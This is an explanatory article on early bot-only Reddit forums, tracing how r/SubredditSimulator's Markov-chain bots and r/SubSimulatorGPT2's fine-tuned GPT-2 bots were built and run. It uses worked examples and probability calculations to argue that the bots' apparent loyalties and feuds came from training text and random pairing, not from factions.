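# Bot-only forums before Chirper: SubSimulatorGPT2 and similar experiments

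## Bots that imitate online communities: the background

In 2019 a bot, a program that runs its own account, posted to a Reddit forum under the title "There is nothing wrong with buying a used car", but the text of the post argued that buying one was not right. A second bot replied, "That's the dumbest thing I have ever read." Engadget's *This AI-powered subreddit has been simulating the real thing for years* (2019) reprinted the exchange.

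The thread came from r/SubSimulatorGPT2, the best known of the bot-only forums, where programs write every post and comment and people only read or vote. The Reddit user disumbrationist built it. Each bot used a language model, a program that writes by predicting the next piece of text, to imitate one human community, such as r/Bitcoin or r/AskScience.

People watched mostly for fun. The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* recommended the forum for its roundabout arguments, small insults and odd snobbery, familiar to any regular Reddit user. The research scientist Janelle Shane, who shared it on Twitter on 5 June 2019, found the bots "sometimes kind to each other, sometimes awful". Daniel Whelan-Shamy and Dominique Carlon of the Queensland University of Technology studied an older forum of the same kind, r/SubredditSimulator. The attraction, as Bruns reported in *The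 Bots of the Subreddit Simulator* (2023), was a space where bots interacted with one another without human participation.

The bots seemed to many readers to take sides, as AI agents seemed to on the social network Moltbook in 2026. Whether that impression was right depends on how the bots produced their text, which changed completely between 2015 and 2019.

### Posts, comments and votes on Reddit

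*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reddit opened in June 2005 and had more than 500 million registered users by 2025. Users gather in subreddits, which are topical forums with their own members, rules and moderators. Subreddit names begin with r/ and usernames with u/.

A member starts a discussion by posting a title, usually with a link or some text. Other members comment on the post or reply to existing comments, so the thread branches. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, which affects what later readers see first. Members tend to reward what sounds right to them, and over the years a subreddit can acquire a recognisable community voice, made up of the vocabulary, topics, attitudes and habits of argument that mark a text as coming from there.

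Bots were common on Reddit long before they had their own forum. Sun and colleagues found 3,389 of them and dated the earliest account to December 2005, six months after the site opened. Many do routine tasks, including AutoModerator, the site's official moderation bot, which has written more than 600 million comments since July 2015. Users reply to bots with "good bot" or "bad bot", and two websites count these replies. A forum full of labelled bots therefore had an audience that already enjoyed bots.

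### Text from a table of word pairs

Programs that imitate a community's writing are older than Reddit. In 1984, a program called Mark V. Shaney was posting to net.singles, a discussion group on Usenet, a network of text forums that predates the web. The name is a pun on "Markov chain". Rob Pike designed the system at Bell Labs, and Bruce Ellis programmed it around code by Don P. Mitchell. It used the group's own posts to generate lines such as "I spent an interesting evening recently with a grain of salt." Many readers thought Shaney was a real person, and some angry readers wanted it shut down.

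Shaney was a Markov chain generator, a program that picks each word based only on the one or two words before it. The program first lists every run of three words in its source text. It then takes a pair of words, finds all the runs that begin with that pair, and picks one of their third words at random. It adds that word to the new text and repeats the procedure with the latest two words.

A corpus of three sentences is enough to show the method at work:

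1. I sold the car to my brother.
2. My brother thinks the cat is lazy.
3. The cat is happy to see the car.

Ignoring capital letters, and treating the end of a sentence as one more thing that can follow a pair, the program builds this table:

| Word pair | What follows it | Word pair | What follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| i sold | the | the cat | is, is |
| sold the | car | cat is | lazy, happy |
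| the car | to, (end) | is lazy | (end) |
| car to | my | is happy | to |
| to my | brother | happy to | see |
| my brother | (end), thinks | to see | the |
| brother thinks | the | see the | car |
| thinks the | cat | | |

Start with "I sold". Only one word can follow, and then one more, which gives "I sold the car". The pair "the car" has two entries, and suppose the draw falls on "to". The text runs on to "my brother", where sentence 1 stopped and sentence 2 continued. Suppose the draw is "thinks", then "happy" when the program reaches "cat is", and finally the end of the sentence at the second "the car". The result is:

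*I sold the car to my brother thinks the cat is happy to see the car.*

Every run of three words in that line occurs somewhere in the corpus, but nobody wrote anything like the whole. It starts with a sale and finishes with the feelings of a cat, because by the time the program reaches "the cat" it retains no trace of "I sold". In symbols, the chance of the next word is

P(next word | last two words) = (times the three words occur together) ÷ (times the pair occurs).

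So "happy" follows "cat is" with probability 1/2. The line above required four choices with that probability, so a program that starts from "I sold" will produce it one time in sixteen.

Having the program look back over more words does not easily solve this. If it looked back three words, "I sold the" could only lead to a word-for-word copy of sentence 1, since the corpus has no other continuation. A larger corpus reduces the problem but does not remove it, because most long runs of words occur only once, however much text is collected, and the table can only continue runs it has already recorded.

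### r/SubredditSimulator in 2015

r/SubredditSimulator, Reddit's first well-known bot-only forum, used this technique. Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator* dates the forum's origin to 1 March 2015, when the Reddit administrator spladug published a script that made fake posts and comments out of Reddit data. On 4 June another administrator, Deimorz, mentioned the script in a discussion, and a user suggested posting some of its output. Deimorz opened the forum two days later. By September it had more than 250 bots, each of which drew its words from one subreddit.

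The bots posted and commented on a fixed schedule. According to The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015), a new post appeared at 58 minutes past every hour, and every three minutes one of the bots could comment on the newest post. That allowed about twenty comments before the next post.

Deimorz barred people from taking part, writing, "This subreddit is intended to be watched, not interacted with." AutoModerator, which Deimorz had also built, enforced the rule. Spectators talked about the bots in a separate forum, r/SubredditSimMeta. The main forum had nearly 70,000 subscribers by the end of August 2015. The code Deimorz published that month was deliberately awkward to set up, because such bots could annoy real users if they posted elsewhere on the site.

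The Markov bots copied words well and quickly. Vice's *Even the bots on this Reddit simulator are full of hate today* reported that within days of the launch, the bots were repeating the abuse that real users were directing at Reddit's chief executive. They were much worse at staying on one subject. The Daily Dot picked out a long title that begins "Open a pizzeria that only serves food made by two different parasites" and moves on to the solar system, some explosions, and then burritos in a pneumatic tube.

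The bots also could not follow a conversation. The Daily Dot noted that they posted replies without really interacting. This was because each bot chose its next word based on its own subreddit's word table and the last word or two of its own sentence, not on the comment it was replying to. When a reply did seem to fit, it was by chance or because the two subreddits shared vocabulary, and readers inferred the rest of the connection.

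### GPT-2 and fine-tuning

The company OpenAI announced a different kind of text generator on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 is a language model: it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word) and writes by drawing from those probabilities. So far this resembles a Markov chain. The difference lies in what the prediction rests on. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives the training objective as predicting the next word from all of the previous words within a text:

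P(next word | all the words so far).

GPT-2 bases its predictions on a limited stretch of preceding text, but one far longer than two words. No table could hold an entry for every possible passage of that length, so GPT-2 uses a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the network's predictions improve. The network can make a prediction for any passage, including one that nobody has written before.

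With GPT-2, a bot on a bot-only forum could base its reply on someone else's post. The model continues the text it is given, called its context, and that text can include the post. If the context is a post about used cars followed by the opening of a comment, the most likely continuations are comments about used cars. OpenAI called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of its context. But OpenAI also reported repetition, abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water, and found that even on familiar subjects only about half the samples were reasonable.

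OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It chose pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points of karma, the site's score for votes received. The training text came from the linked pages and didn't include the Reddit comments about them. GPT-2 learned general written English from this text, and it needed further training to imitate a particular subreddit.

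OpenAI did not publish the full GPT-2 model at first because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released four sizes in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists a model with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The first two were originally listed as 117 and 345 million, and hobbyists' posts use those older figures. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* announced the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of the output on a ten-point scale. The May model scored 6.07 and the full model 6.91, so the model available to hobbyists by the spring was already fairly convincing.

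To make a model sound like a particular community, bot makers used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. The model is still trained to predict the next word, but its parameters start from the values set in general training and shift so that it predicts the new text better. It keeps most of its grammar and general vocabulary, while its output becomes more like the new text. OpenAI's example was a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, which wrote reviews for a given star rating and product category. disumbrationist did the same with the posts and comments of individual subreddits.

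Fine-tuning can make a language model produce partisan text as readily as product reviews. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got synthetic propaganda for each. Which ideology the model wrote for depended on the text that somebody had picked, and a bot's apparent loyalty to its subreddit may reflect the same kind of choice.

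Some press reports from 2019 confuse the two generations of bots. Engadget described r/SubredditSimulator as consisting "solely of neural network bots" but a few paragraphs later quoted its moderator's explanation that the posts came from Markov chains. The moderator was right, as the description of Deimorz's code, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *SubredditSimulator*, also gives Markov chains as the method. disumbrationist's introductory post for the newer forum, *What is this?*, names the move from "a simple markov chain model" to GPT-2 as the main difference between the two projects. Engadget had probably mixed up the forums, since it illustrated its article on the older one with Shane's tweet about the newer one. The article labels the used-car thread as GPT-2, but another exchange, between bots for r/AdviceAnimals and r/atheism, has no label and may well be Markov output, so it is poor evidence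 about either forum.

### From 2015 to Chirper

The main events of the period, in order:

- June 2015: Deimorz opens r/SubredditSimulator.
- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 attracts press attention in June, while the two larger models are still unreleased.
- January 2020: disumbrationist moves the forum to the full 1.5-billion-parameter model.
- Late 2020 and 2021: GPT-2 forums are at their busiest. Sun and colleagues found four distinct communities of GPT-2 bots on Reddit in 2021. By 2024 these had largely dissolved, and only r/SubSimGPT2Interactive, which let people join in, had grown.
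- June 2022: Yannic Kilcher releases ten bots, running on a model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, onto the board itself. They post 30,000 times in two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board's politics section, according to Fortune's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan by Yannic Kilcher draw ethics questions* (2022).
- August 2022: *Social Simulacra* (2022) presents SimReddit, which uses GPT-2's successor GPT-3 to generate whole subreddit conversations from a statement of the community's goal and rules.
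- April 2023: Chirper opens, a social network in the style of Twitter on which every account belongs to a language model.

Chirper launched in April 2023. Li, Yang and Zhao (2023) give that date in *Are you in a Masquerade?* and collected posts from that month onwards, and Boing Boing's *Chirper is a social network for artificial intelligences* (2023) called the site "brand new" on 27 April.

Chirper is a natural place to end this period because its accounts did more than write. A person supplied a description of a character and had no further control over the account. The model, which was ChatGPT at the time, then chose whether the account would post, reply, like something or follow another account. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) adds that each account had a memory of its past posts and actions. The bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 had no list of accounts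 to follow and no record of earlier threads.

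## How a subreddit was turned into a bot

disumbrationist published the method in enough detail for another hobbyist to repeat most of it. Each bot began as a large text file of one subreddit's posts and comments, and disumbrationist then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on that file. The recipe contained no description of a character and no list of opinions to defend, so any apparent loyalty had to come from the training text.

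### The training file

The text came from Pushshift, an independent archive of Reddit. For each subreddit, disumbrationist downloaded a selection of comments, usually up to about 500,000, along with the titles, links and text of posts. *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild* (Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq, 2021), which used the forum's output to test ways of tracing a text to the model that wrote it, gives the amount as 500,000 posts and comments for every bot. disumbrationist described that number as a typical maximum, so small subreddits presumably supplied less.

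Some subreddits got a bot because their Markov versions had been popular on r/SubredditSimulator. Others got one because disumbrationist expected them to be interesting or amusing, and readers could request more. Choosing subreddits for entertainment probably favoured communities with a distinctive style.

The result was usually a plain text file of 80 to 120 megabytes. With 500,000 comments, that is around 200 characters each, or a couple of sentences, including the extra information described below.

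GPT-2 takes in text as a single stream, so disumbrationist had to include facts such as "this is a reply" in the text itself. Markers showed where each item began and ended and whether it was a post, a top-level comment (one that answers the post directly) or a reply to another comment. A file of comments without these markers would have taught the model how members write, but very little about how they answer each other. disumbrationist separated top-level comments from replies because the two often differ in length, style and content.

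The file also recorded who was answering what. Reddit gives every post and comment a short ID, such as bo26lv. disumbrationist placed a comment's own ID at its end and the ID of its parent, the item it answers, at its start. An invented thread with shortened IDs would look like this:

| Kind of item | Parent's ID | Text | Own ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | (none) | Is it worth buying a used car? | a1 |
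| Top-level comment | a1 | Only if a mechanic has looked at it. | b2 |
| Reply | b2 | Mechanics miss things too. | c3 |
| Top-level comment | a1 | Buy a bike. | d4 |

"b2" appears twice just before the text of the reply, once at the end of the mechanic comment and once at the start of the reply. A model that learns to match the two IDs can identify the mechanic comment as the one to answer. Without the IDs, it would have to rely on the wording alone.

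The position of the IDs mattered because GPT-2's window, the text it can take into account at once, holds at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). disumbrationist hoped that GPT-2 could detect matching IDs placed close together, even within a small window. The order of the file also helped. It followed Reddit's "sort by top" view, with the highest-voted comments first and replies under the comments they answer, so the first reply to a comment came straight after it.

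The scheme was weaker for later comments. In the example, the parent of "Buy a bike" is the post, three items back. In a thread with hundreds of comments, the post would have dropped out of the window, and the model could not have matched the ID at the start of the comment to it. disumbrationist called the IDs an attempt to teach the nesting pattern and did not report testing how well they worked.

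The information that disumbrationist listed did not include usernames or vote counts. If two members of r/Bitcoin argued for ten comments, the file showed ten replies but not that only two people had written them. A model could learn from this how one comment in the subreddit tends to answer another, but it had almost no way to learn that a particular person always took the same side or that two people had interacted before. Each bot imitated the subreddit's members collectively, under one account name.

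### Fine-tuning a copy of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 without the code for fine-tuning it and declined to supply any when asked. disumbrationist used code written by a programmer known as nshepperd, and also credited a tutorial by the writer Gwern Branwen. This was very probably *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, which explains how to fine-tune GPT-2 on a large collection of English verse. The tutorial recommends regular, compact formatting, because padding uses up space in the context window that could hold meaningful text. disumbrationist's IDs and markers also took up space, but they taught the model about threads.

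The model was the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the second smallest of four, which hobbyists knew as 345M. Diwan and colleagues call it "GPT2 small (345 MB)", which confuses parameters with megabytes. The model takes up about 1.5 gigabytes on disk and was close to the largest a hobbyist could train on an ordinary graphics card.

disumbrationist usually let each model train for about 20,000 steps. At each step the program takes a stretch of the file and works out what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It then changes all the parameters slightly so that those probabilities would have been higher.

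How much of the file a bot went through is unknown, because disumbrationist did not say how much text each step used. If each step used one full window of 1,024 tokens, 20,000 steps would cover about 20 million tokens. A 100-megabyte file of English contains roughly 25 million tokens, at four characters per token, so the training would have covered about four-fifths as much text as the file held.

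Experiments with verse can help show whether the bots were writing new comments or repeating old ones, because the poetry collection was 117 megabytes, about the size of a subreddit's file. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* reports a sample, taken about 50,000 steps into one training run, that opens with a nearly word-for-word copy of Thomas Gray's *Elegy Written in a Country Churchyard*. After twelve lines, the sample continues with new verses about the moon. Another sample contains 87 lines of Shelley's "To a Skylark". The copying affected poems that appeared many times in the collection, which held eight copies of Gray's poem and about twelve of Shelley's.

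By analogy, a community bot was most likely to copy whatever its subreddit repeated, such as moderators' notices and running jokes, and to produce new wording elsewhere. Copying is a greater risk with smaller training files. One hobbyist fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1.3 megabytes of r/AskReddit titles, and some of the output was very close to real titles. disumbrationist's files were about eighty times larger.

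### What the training score measures

Fine-tuning improves a single number. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write it out for a model they built at the software company Salesforce, and GPT-2's training uses the same one. For a text made up of the tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the training tries to raise

log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + log p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given everything before it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative logarithms, so a higher total means better prediction.

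Suppose the r/Bitcoin file contains a comment with the words "bitcoin will replace banks", and the model gives "banks" a probability of 0.05 after "bitcoin will replace". That term is log 0.05, or about −3.0. If a small change to the parameters raises the probability to 0.20, the term rises to about −1.6, and the change counts as an improvement in training only because somebody in r/Bitcoin wrote "banks" at that point. Whether bitcoin will replace banks doesn't affect the calculation. If a subreddit that makes fun of bitcoin quoted the same sentence as a joke, the calculation for its bot would be the same.

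The objective therefore favours a bot that sounds like its community. It does not require the bot to hold the community's beliefs, and it even works against a bot that is more loyal than the members are. Suppose that when a certain question comes up, 90 per cent of the comments in the file defend bitcoin and 10 per cent attack it, and nothing earlier in the text shows which kind is coming. If the model gives a defence the probability q, its average score is

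0.9 log q + 0.1 log (1 − q).

This score is highest when q is 0.9, where it is about −0.33. A model that defended bitcoin 99 times out of 100 would score lower, at about −0.47, and further training would push it back towards 90 per cent. The best-scoring r/Bitcoin bot therefore argues against bitcoin one time in ten, which a person who believed in bitcoin would not do.

disumbrationist's experiments with another community show how literal this kind of imitation was. disumbrationist trained GPT-2 on political discussion threads from r/slatestarcodex, a forum for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. In one place the output had "[removed]" where a comment should have been, and disumbrationist had to explain that no moderator had removed anything. The model had generated the word, as it sometimes did, because Reddit displays it in place of comments that moderators take down. Readers also noticed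 links with convincing addresses that led to articles nobody had written. A member of a forum gives a link because there is something at the other end. The model produced one because links often occur at that point in a comment.

*CTRL* gives more direct evidence about opinions. Keskar and colleagues trained their model on text from many sources, including 45 subreddits, with a label at the start of each passage showing its source. They could then take a sentence and rank the labels by how probable the sentence was under each. For "Global warming is a lie.", the top three were r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. For the contradictory sentence "Global warming is a real phenomenon.", they were a general collection of web pages, r/changemyview and, again, r/science.

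Keskar and colleagues explain that competing claims often appear in the same places, and that their model does not distinguish true associations from false ones. A science forum could easily contain both sentences, one of them perhaps quoted to refute it. The ranking also depended on punctuation. Without its full stop, "Global warming is a lie" was matched first to r/eli5, where people ask for simple explanations. If the model had stored something like a community's settled opinion, a full stop should not have changed the result. The test used a different model from disumbrationist's, but both learned to predict Reddit text with the same objective.

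Predicting text accurately can still require a model to keep track of what the writer believes. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a hypothetical encyclopedia written by three kinds of authors with different beliefs, in which each article has a single author. A model continues an article better if it infers which kind of author is writing, because the rest of the article will agree with that author's beliefs. In an experiment along these lines, the internal state of a small network contained information about the author.

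Because of this, the arithmetic above applies less strictly to a community bot. Once a comment has begun as an attack on bitcoin, the most likely continuation is more of the attack, so the bot may well be consistent from the first sentence to the last. But it is expressing the beliefs of the sort of person who would have written that opening. Its next comment starts from a different text and may express the beliefs of a different sort of person. Consistency within a comment is therefore weak evidence that the bot holds the same position from one thread to the next.

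### Hybrid threads

disumbrationist also tried crossing subreddits with books. The hope was to read, for example, a tale for r/shortscarystories in the manner of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, or a thread from r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in which every comment sounded like the English essayist G. K. Chesterton. Several methods failed before one gave results that disumbrationist thought decent. It required a second set of models, fine-tuned on text from outside Reddit. The first four covered Lovecraft, Chesterton, the novelist Marcel Proust and the Bible.

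The subreddit model and the style model worked together on every token. Both received the same text so far, and each gave a probability to every possible next token. If p is the subreddit model's probability for a token and q is the style model's, the program gave that token the score

√((1 − w)p² + wq²),

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the style model. The program divided the scores by their total, so that they added up to 1, and drew the next token from the 40 most probable ones.

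A case with only three possible words shows what the weight does:

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit model (p) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Style model (q) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Score at w = 0.3 | 0.505 | 0.274 | 0.392 |
| Probability at w = 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Score at w = 0.5 | 0.430 | 0.255 | 0.500 |
| Probability at w = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

At w = 0.3, the subreddit model's top word, A, is still the most likely choice. At equal weights, the style model's top word, C, is more likely. The switch comes at a weight of about 0.42, before the halfway point, because the style model gives C a higher probability (0.70) than the subreddit model gives A (0.60). Squaring the probabilities further increases the influence of the model with the stronger preference. At w = 0.3, word C has a probability of 0.34 under disumbrationist's formula, compared with 0.28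 under an ordinary weighted average.

In practice, disumbrationist began with equal weights and found that the outside style tended to overwhelm the subreddit's, sometimes making it hard to tell which subreddit model was involved. For most pairings, disumbrationist came to prefer a weight of about 0.3. The effect could also build up as a comment grew longer. Once the program had drawn a few of Lovecraft's words, they became part of the text that both models were continuing, so the subreddit model had to predict what follows a Lovecraftian opening.

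The style models had not been trained on Reddit's post and reply markers, so the program used the subreddit model's probabilities for those tokens instead of applying the formula. It did the same for line breaks, because titles and many comments otherwise ran on far too long. The formula then divided the remaining probability among the other tokens. If the subreddit model gave these special tokens 10 per cent in total, the three words in the example would share the other 90 per cent, which at w = 0.3 gives them about 0.39, 0.21 and 0.30. The subreddit model therefore controlled the thread's structure, while both models influenced the wording.

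The hybrids were less coherent than ordinary threads, especially where the subreddit and the book had little in common. Comment IDs sometimes appeared in the middle of a comment because the style models treated them as normal text. For the launch, disumbrationist posted only hybrids for 24 hours, choosing the better ones because there were too many to post in a day. Those threads were therefore somewhat better than the method's typical output. Afterwards, hybrids appeared only occasionally.

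The usual accounts posted the hybrids, and only a tag beside the title, such as "hybrid:lovecraft", distinguished them from ordinary posts. On the same day, an account could imitate its subreddit alone in one post and a mixture of that subreddit and the Bible in another. disumbrationist could change a single number to control how much the writing differed from the subreddit's own.

### One model for all the subreddits

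When disumbrationist moved the forum to the full GPT-2 on 12 January 2020, a single model replaced the separate ones. Gwern (2020), in *January 2020 News*, writes that "we" trained the model on 10 gigabytes of text from about 100 subreddits, so disumbrationist evidently had help. The amount of text per subreddit, about 100 megabytes, was much the same as before. The announcement also promised 22 new bots, which matches the difference between the 108 bots Diwan and colleagues found in the months up to January 2020 and the 130 subreddits on disumbrationist's later list.

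The old arrangement can be written as

p(next token | text; weights of subreddit s)

and the new one as

p(next token | text, label s; shared weights).

The weights are the model's parameters. In the first line, s specifies which model to use. To get a comment from r/AskMen, the program loaded the r/AskMen model, which had been fine-tuned only on that subreddit's file. In the second line, there is only one model, and s is on the other side of the semicolon because it is now part of the model's input. The input text has to identify the subreddit to imitate, and the subreddit's name is enough.

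The 108 separate models had about 38 billion parameters between them, while the new shared model had 1.5 billion, about a twenty-fifth as many. Yet each bot now wrote with a model more than four times as large as its old one. The bots probably shared a model for practical reasons. When Branwen and a collaborator, Shawn Presser, fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on poetry, it did not fit on their graphics cards, so they had to use a group of TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. That process was slow, and repeating it for each of 130 subreddits would have been a very large job for hobbyists.

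Labels of this kind were already known to work. *CTRL* depends on them, and its samples show how much a label can change the output. Keskar and colleagues gave the model the opening "My neighbor is" under two labels, without changing its parameters. Under the relationship advice label, it continued "a jerk and I don't know what to do", while under the legal advice label, it wrote that the neighbour was threatening to sue over the use of a pool.

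Branwen had tried something similar on a smaller scale, putting a book's number in front of every line of verse. In a few samples the number changed after the first line, and the model then seemed to drop that line's subject and rhymes. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* takes this as a sign that the model had learned to switch books when the number changed, but notes that the samples are limited evidence. *CTRL* provides stronger evidence because it compares different labels on the same opening.

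Until the upgrade in January 2020, the r/AskMen and r/AskWomen bots were separate models with their own weights, and no prompt would have turned one into the other. Both had started from the same copy of GPT-2, and Diwan and colleagues saw traces of this in the bots' vocabulary, which combined words from the general training with words from each subreddit. After the upgrade, a single network wrote for all the bots, under a different label for each.

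Sharing the parameters also meant that every community's text affected every bot. The old r/AskMen model learned about r/AskWomen only from what r/AskMen members wrote about it, apart from anything in GPT-2's original training. The shared model trained on comments from both subreddits, so each subreddit's comments changed the parameters used to generate the other's. This could help a subreddit with little text, since its bot could draw on patterns from the rest.

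One network can still produce quite different voices, as the two neighbours in *CTRL* show, so the upgrade did not have to make the bots more alike. It does affect how much their agreement counts as evidence. If several bots took the same position in a 2019 thread, separately trained models had reached it, though from a common starting point, whereas in February 2020 the same parameters produced every comment.

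The date therefore matters to anyone who uses the forum as evidence. Diwan and colleagues studied 401,214 comments posted between June 2019 and January 2020. Almost all of them came from the separate models, so the results may not apply to later threads. When the r/AskWomen bot contradicted the r/AskMen bot in those threads, a single network had written both sides, and the only lasting difference between the two bots was the label.

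## How the bots' threads were put together

disumbrationist wrote a program to run the forum once the models were trained. It decided which bot would write next and what text that bot's model would receive. The bots made neither decision, so an apparent alliance or feud has to be checked against what the program did.

### From a random draw to a thread

The program first picked a subreddit at random. It gave that subreddit's model the marker that opens a post, and the model generated a title and either a link or text. To get a top-level comment, the program gave the model the post and the marker for that type of comment. For a reply, it also supplied the parent comment. Each time, it filled in the correct parent ID to match the pattern in the training file.

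The invented used-car thread from the training example would have worked like this:

| Next item | Text the model received before the marker |
|---|---|
| Post | (nothing) |
| Top-level comment | Is it worth buying a used car? |
| Reply | Is it worth buying a used car? / Only if a mechanic has looked at it. |
| Reply to the reply | Is it worth buying a used car? / Mechanics miss things too. |

The last row leaves out the advice about seeing a mechanic. According to disumbrationist, the context was the post plus the parent comment, even for replies to replies. The model therefore had to answer "Mechanics miss things too" without the comment that first mentioned mechanics.

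Top-level comments were also independent of each other, because each model received only the post and none of the other comments. Five comments mocking a post's author could therefore look like the bots ganging up when each had been generated separately.

GPT-2's context window could have held more, around twenty comments of average length. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) took real Reddit threads and replaced every human comment with a generated one, keeping the original reply structure and comment lengths. Each comment came from a new instance of a language model, which had no memory of writing earlier ones but could follow the whole discussion because it was given the post and all the comments generated so far. The program disumbrationist wrote did not supply this transcript.

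disumbrationist stopped at replies to replies. Further down, the text usually became less coherent, and the models occasionally produced metadata in the wrong format. The first problem probably grew because each comment became part of the context for the next, so one that wandered off the subject gave its successor a worse start. The limit left room for three comments in a branch, while two people on Reddit can argue for dozens.

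A new thread appeared every 20 to 30 minutes, compared with one an hour on r/SubredditSimulator. Although disumbrationist did not say how many comments each thread had, Diwan and colleagues counted 401,214 comments over roughly seven months, which comes to an estimated 25 to 40 per thread at the posting rate above.

It is uncertain how much of this ran without supervision, and *There's a subreddit populated entirely by AI personifications of other subreddits*, a Verge article reposted by gotcha!, could not establish how automatic the posting was. At least the hybrids that disumbrationist picked for the launch were complete before anyone could read or vote on them.

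### Mixed and subreddit-specific threads

In a mixed thread, the program drew a new subreddit before every comment, much as r/SubredditSimulator had done. In a subreddit-specific thread, one subreddit's bot wrote the post and all the comments. disumbrationist found the subreddit-specific threads usually more coherent and made them three quarters of the regular schedule.

Subreddit-specific threads were more coherent, probably because they resembled the models' training data. The r/Bitcoin model, for example, was trained on r/Bitcoin posts followed by r/Bitcoin comments. In a mixed thread, it might have to comment on a post from the r/ShittyFoodPorn bot, but its training file had few examples of r/Bitcoin users responding to posts like that.

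Before the upgrade of January 2020, the model also had no label showing that the post came from another subreddit, since the metadata disumbrationist listed did not include subreddit names. In effect, the r/Bitcoin model continued the text as if somebody had posted the food in r/Bitcoin. gotcha! told readers they could watch r/Bitcoin argue with r/ShittyFoodPorn. Readers could see both account names, but the models received only the words, so any clue to the other community had to come from those.

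Subreddit-specific threads are easy to misread in a different way, because one model wrote every side of what could look like a quarrel among members of a subreddit. The same article describes a thread full of "r/AmItheAsshole bots", but there was only one such bot, replying to itself. If the two kinds of thread were about equally long, three quarters of an average bot's comments were replies to its own posts or comments.

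### What the bots lacked

A faction is a group of agents that favours its own members and acts together, against or apart from others, over time. The bots lacked several things a faction requires.

The bots had no memory between threads. A model generated each comment from its fixed parameters and the context that the program supplied, and it stored nothing afterwards. An argument in one thread therefore could not affect how two bots replied to each other in another, as it could with people. Even within a thread, if the program drew the same bot twice, the context for its second comment included its first only if that was the parent comment.

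The program also chose by random draw which bot answered which, so if the r/AskMen bot answered the r/AskWomen bot, it was because the program had paired them. Among people, a pattern of replies can reveal who belongs with whom, because people show loyalty partly by defending friends and ignoring others. The pattern of replies on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 showed only the results of the draw.

The bots did not learn from votes or replies, because disumbrationist had finished training the models before they posted. A newcomer to an ordinary subreddit may learn what the group expects by getting votes for one kind of remark and abuse for another, but the bots' parameters changed only in the upgrade of January 2020. That upgrade used text scraped from the human subreddits, so it did not take into account how people or other bots had received a bot's earlier comments.

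The program also gave the bots no goal. A model generated each comment one token at a time, and nothing in the procedure measured whether the comment had won an argument or helped another bot. Members of a faction need a common purpose, even if it is only keeping outsiders away.

Finally, the bots could only produce text. Janelle Shane wrote in a tweet, which Engadget reprinted, that "they keep trying to ban each other's posts". Moderators' notices are common on Reddit, and a model could easily write one. But the program could not act on the notice by removing a post or shutting out an account, as a human group can to enforce its boundaries.

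Fixed parameters could make a bot behave consistently over time even without a memory. If the r/AskMen model tended to answer a certain opinion with scorn, it would do so in June and again in December, and a regular reader would see lasting hostility. But the scorn would depend on the opinion and its wording. The model would respond the same way if the r/AskMen bot itself had written the comment, since the context did not name the author. Members of a faction, by contrast, often treat the same remark differently depending on who made it.

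### How often two bots met

Even with a memory, any two bots would have had little shared history to remember. As an illustration, suppose that the program draws from 130 subreddits with equal chances and that a mixed thread has ten comments, each from a fresh draw. The chance that two particular subreddits both comment is

1 − 2 × (129/130)¹⁰ + (128/130)¹⁰ ≈ 0.005,

or about 0.5 per cent. The formula starts from certainty, subtracts the chance that each subreddit is absent, and adds back the chance that both are, which it has subtracted twice.

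With a new thread every 20 to 30 minutes and a quarter of them mixed, there would be 12 to 18 mixed threads a day. At 15 a day, the two bots would comment in the same thread about once every 13 days, and neither would have any record of the previous one.

Ten comments is probably too few, given the estimate of 25 to 40. With thirty, the chance rises to about 4 per cent, and the two bots share a thread every day or two. But sharing a thread does not mean that one answers the other. A given reply joins these two bots, in one order or the other, with probability

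2 ÷ 130² = 1/8,450.

If half of the thirty comments are replies, mixed threads get 225 replies a day, and one of these two bots replies to the other about once every 38 days.

A dispute needs at least one more turn, in which the first bot answers the second. The program would have to draw the first bot again, and the chance of that is 1 in 130. Even if all 225 replies received an answer, these two bots would complete such an exchange only about once in thirteen years.

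The forum had 8,385 possible pairs of bots, however, so on the same assumptions one pair or another would complete a three-comment exchange once or twice a day. Anyone who collected these exchanges would soon have many that looked like personal feuds, although almost none of the pairs would appear twice.

### How people chose the famous threads

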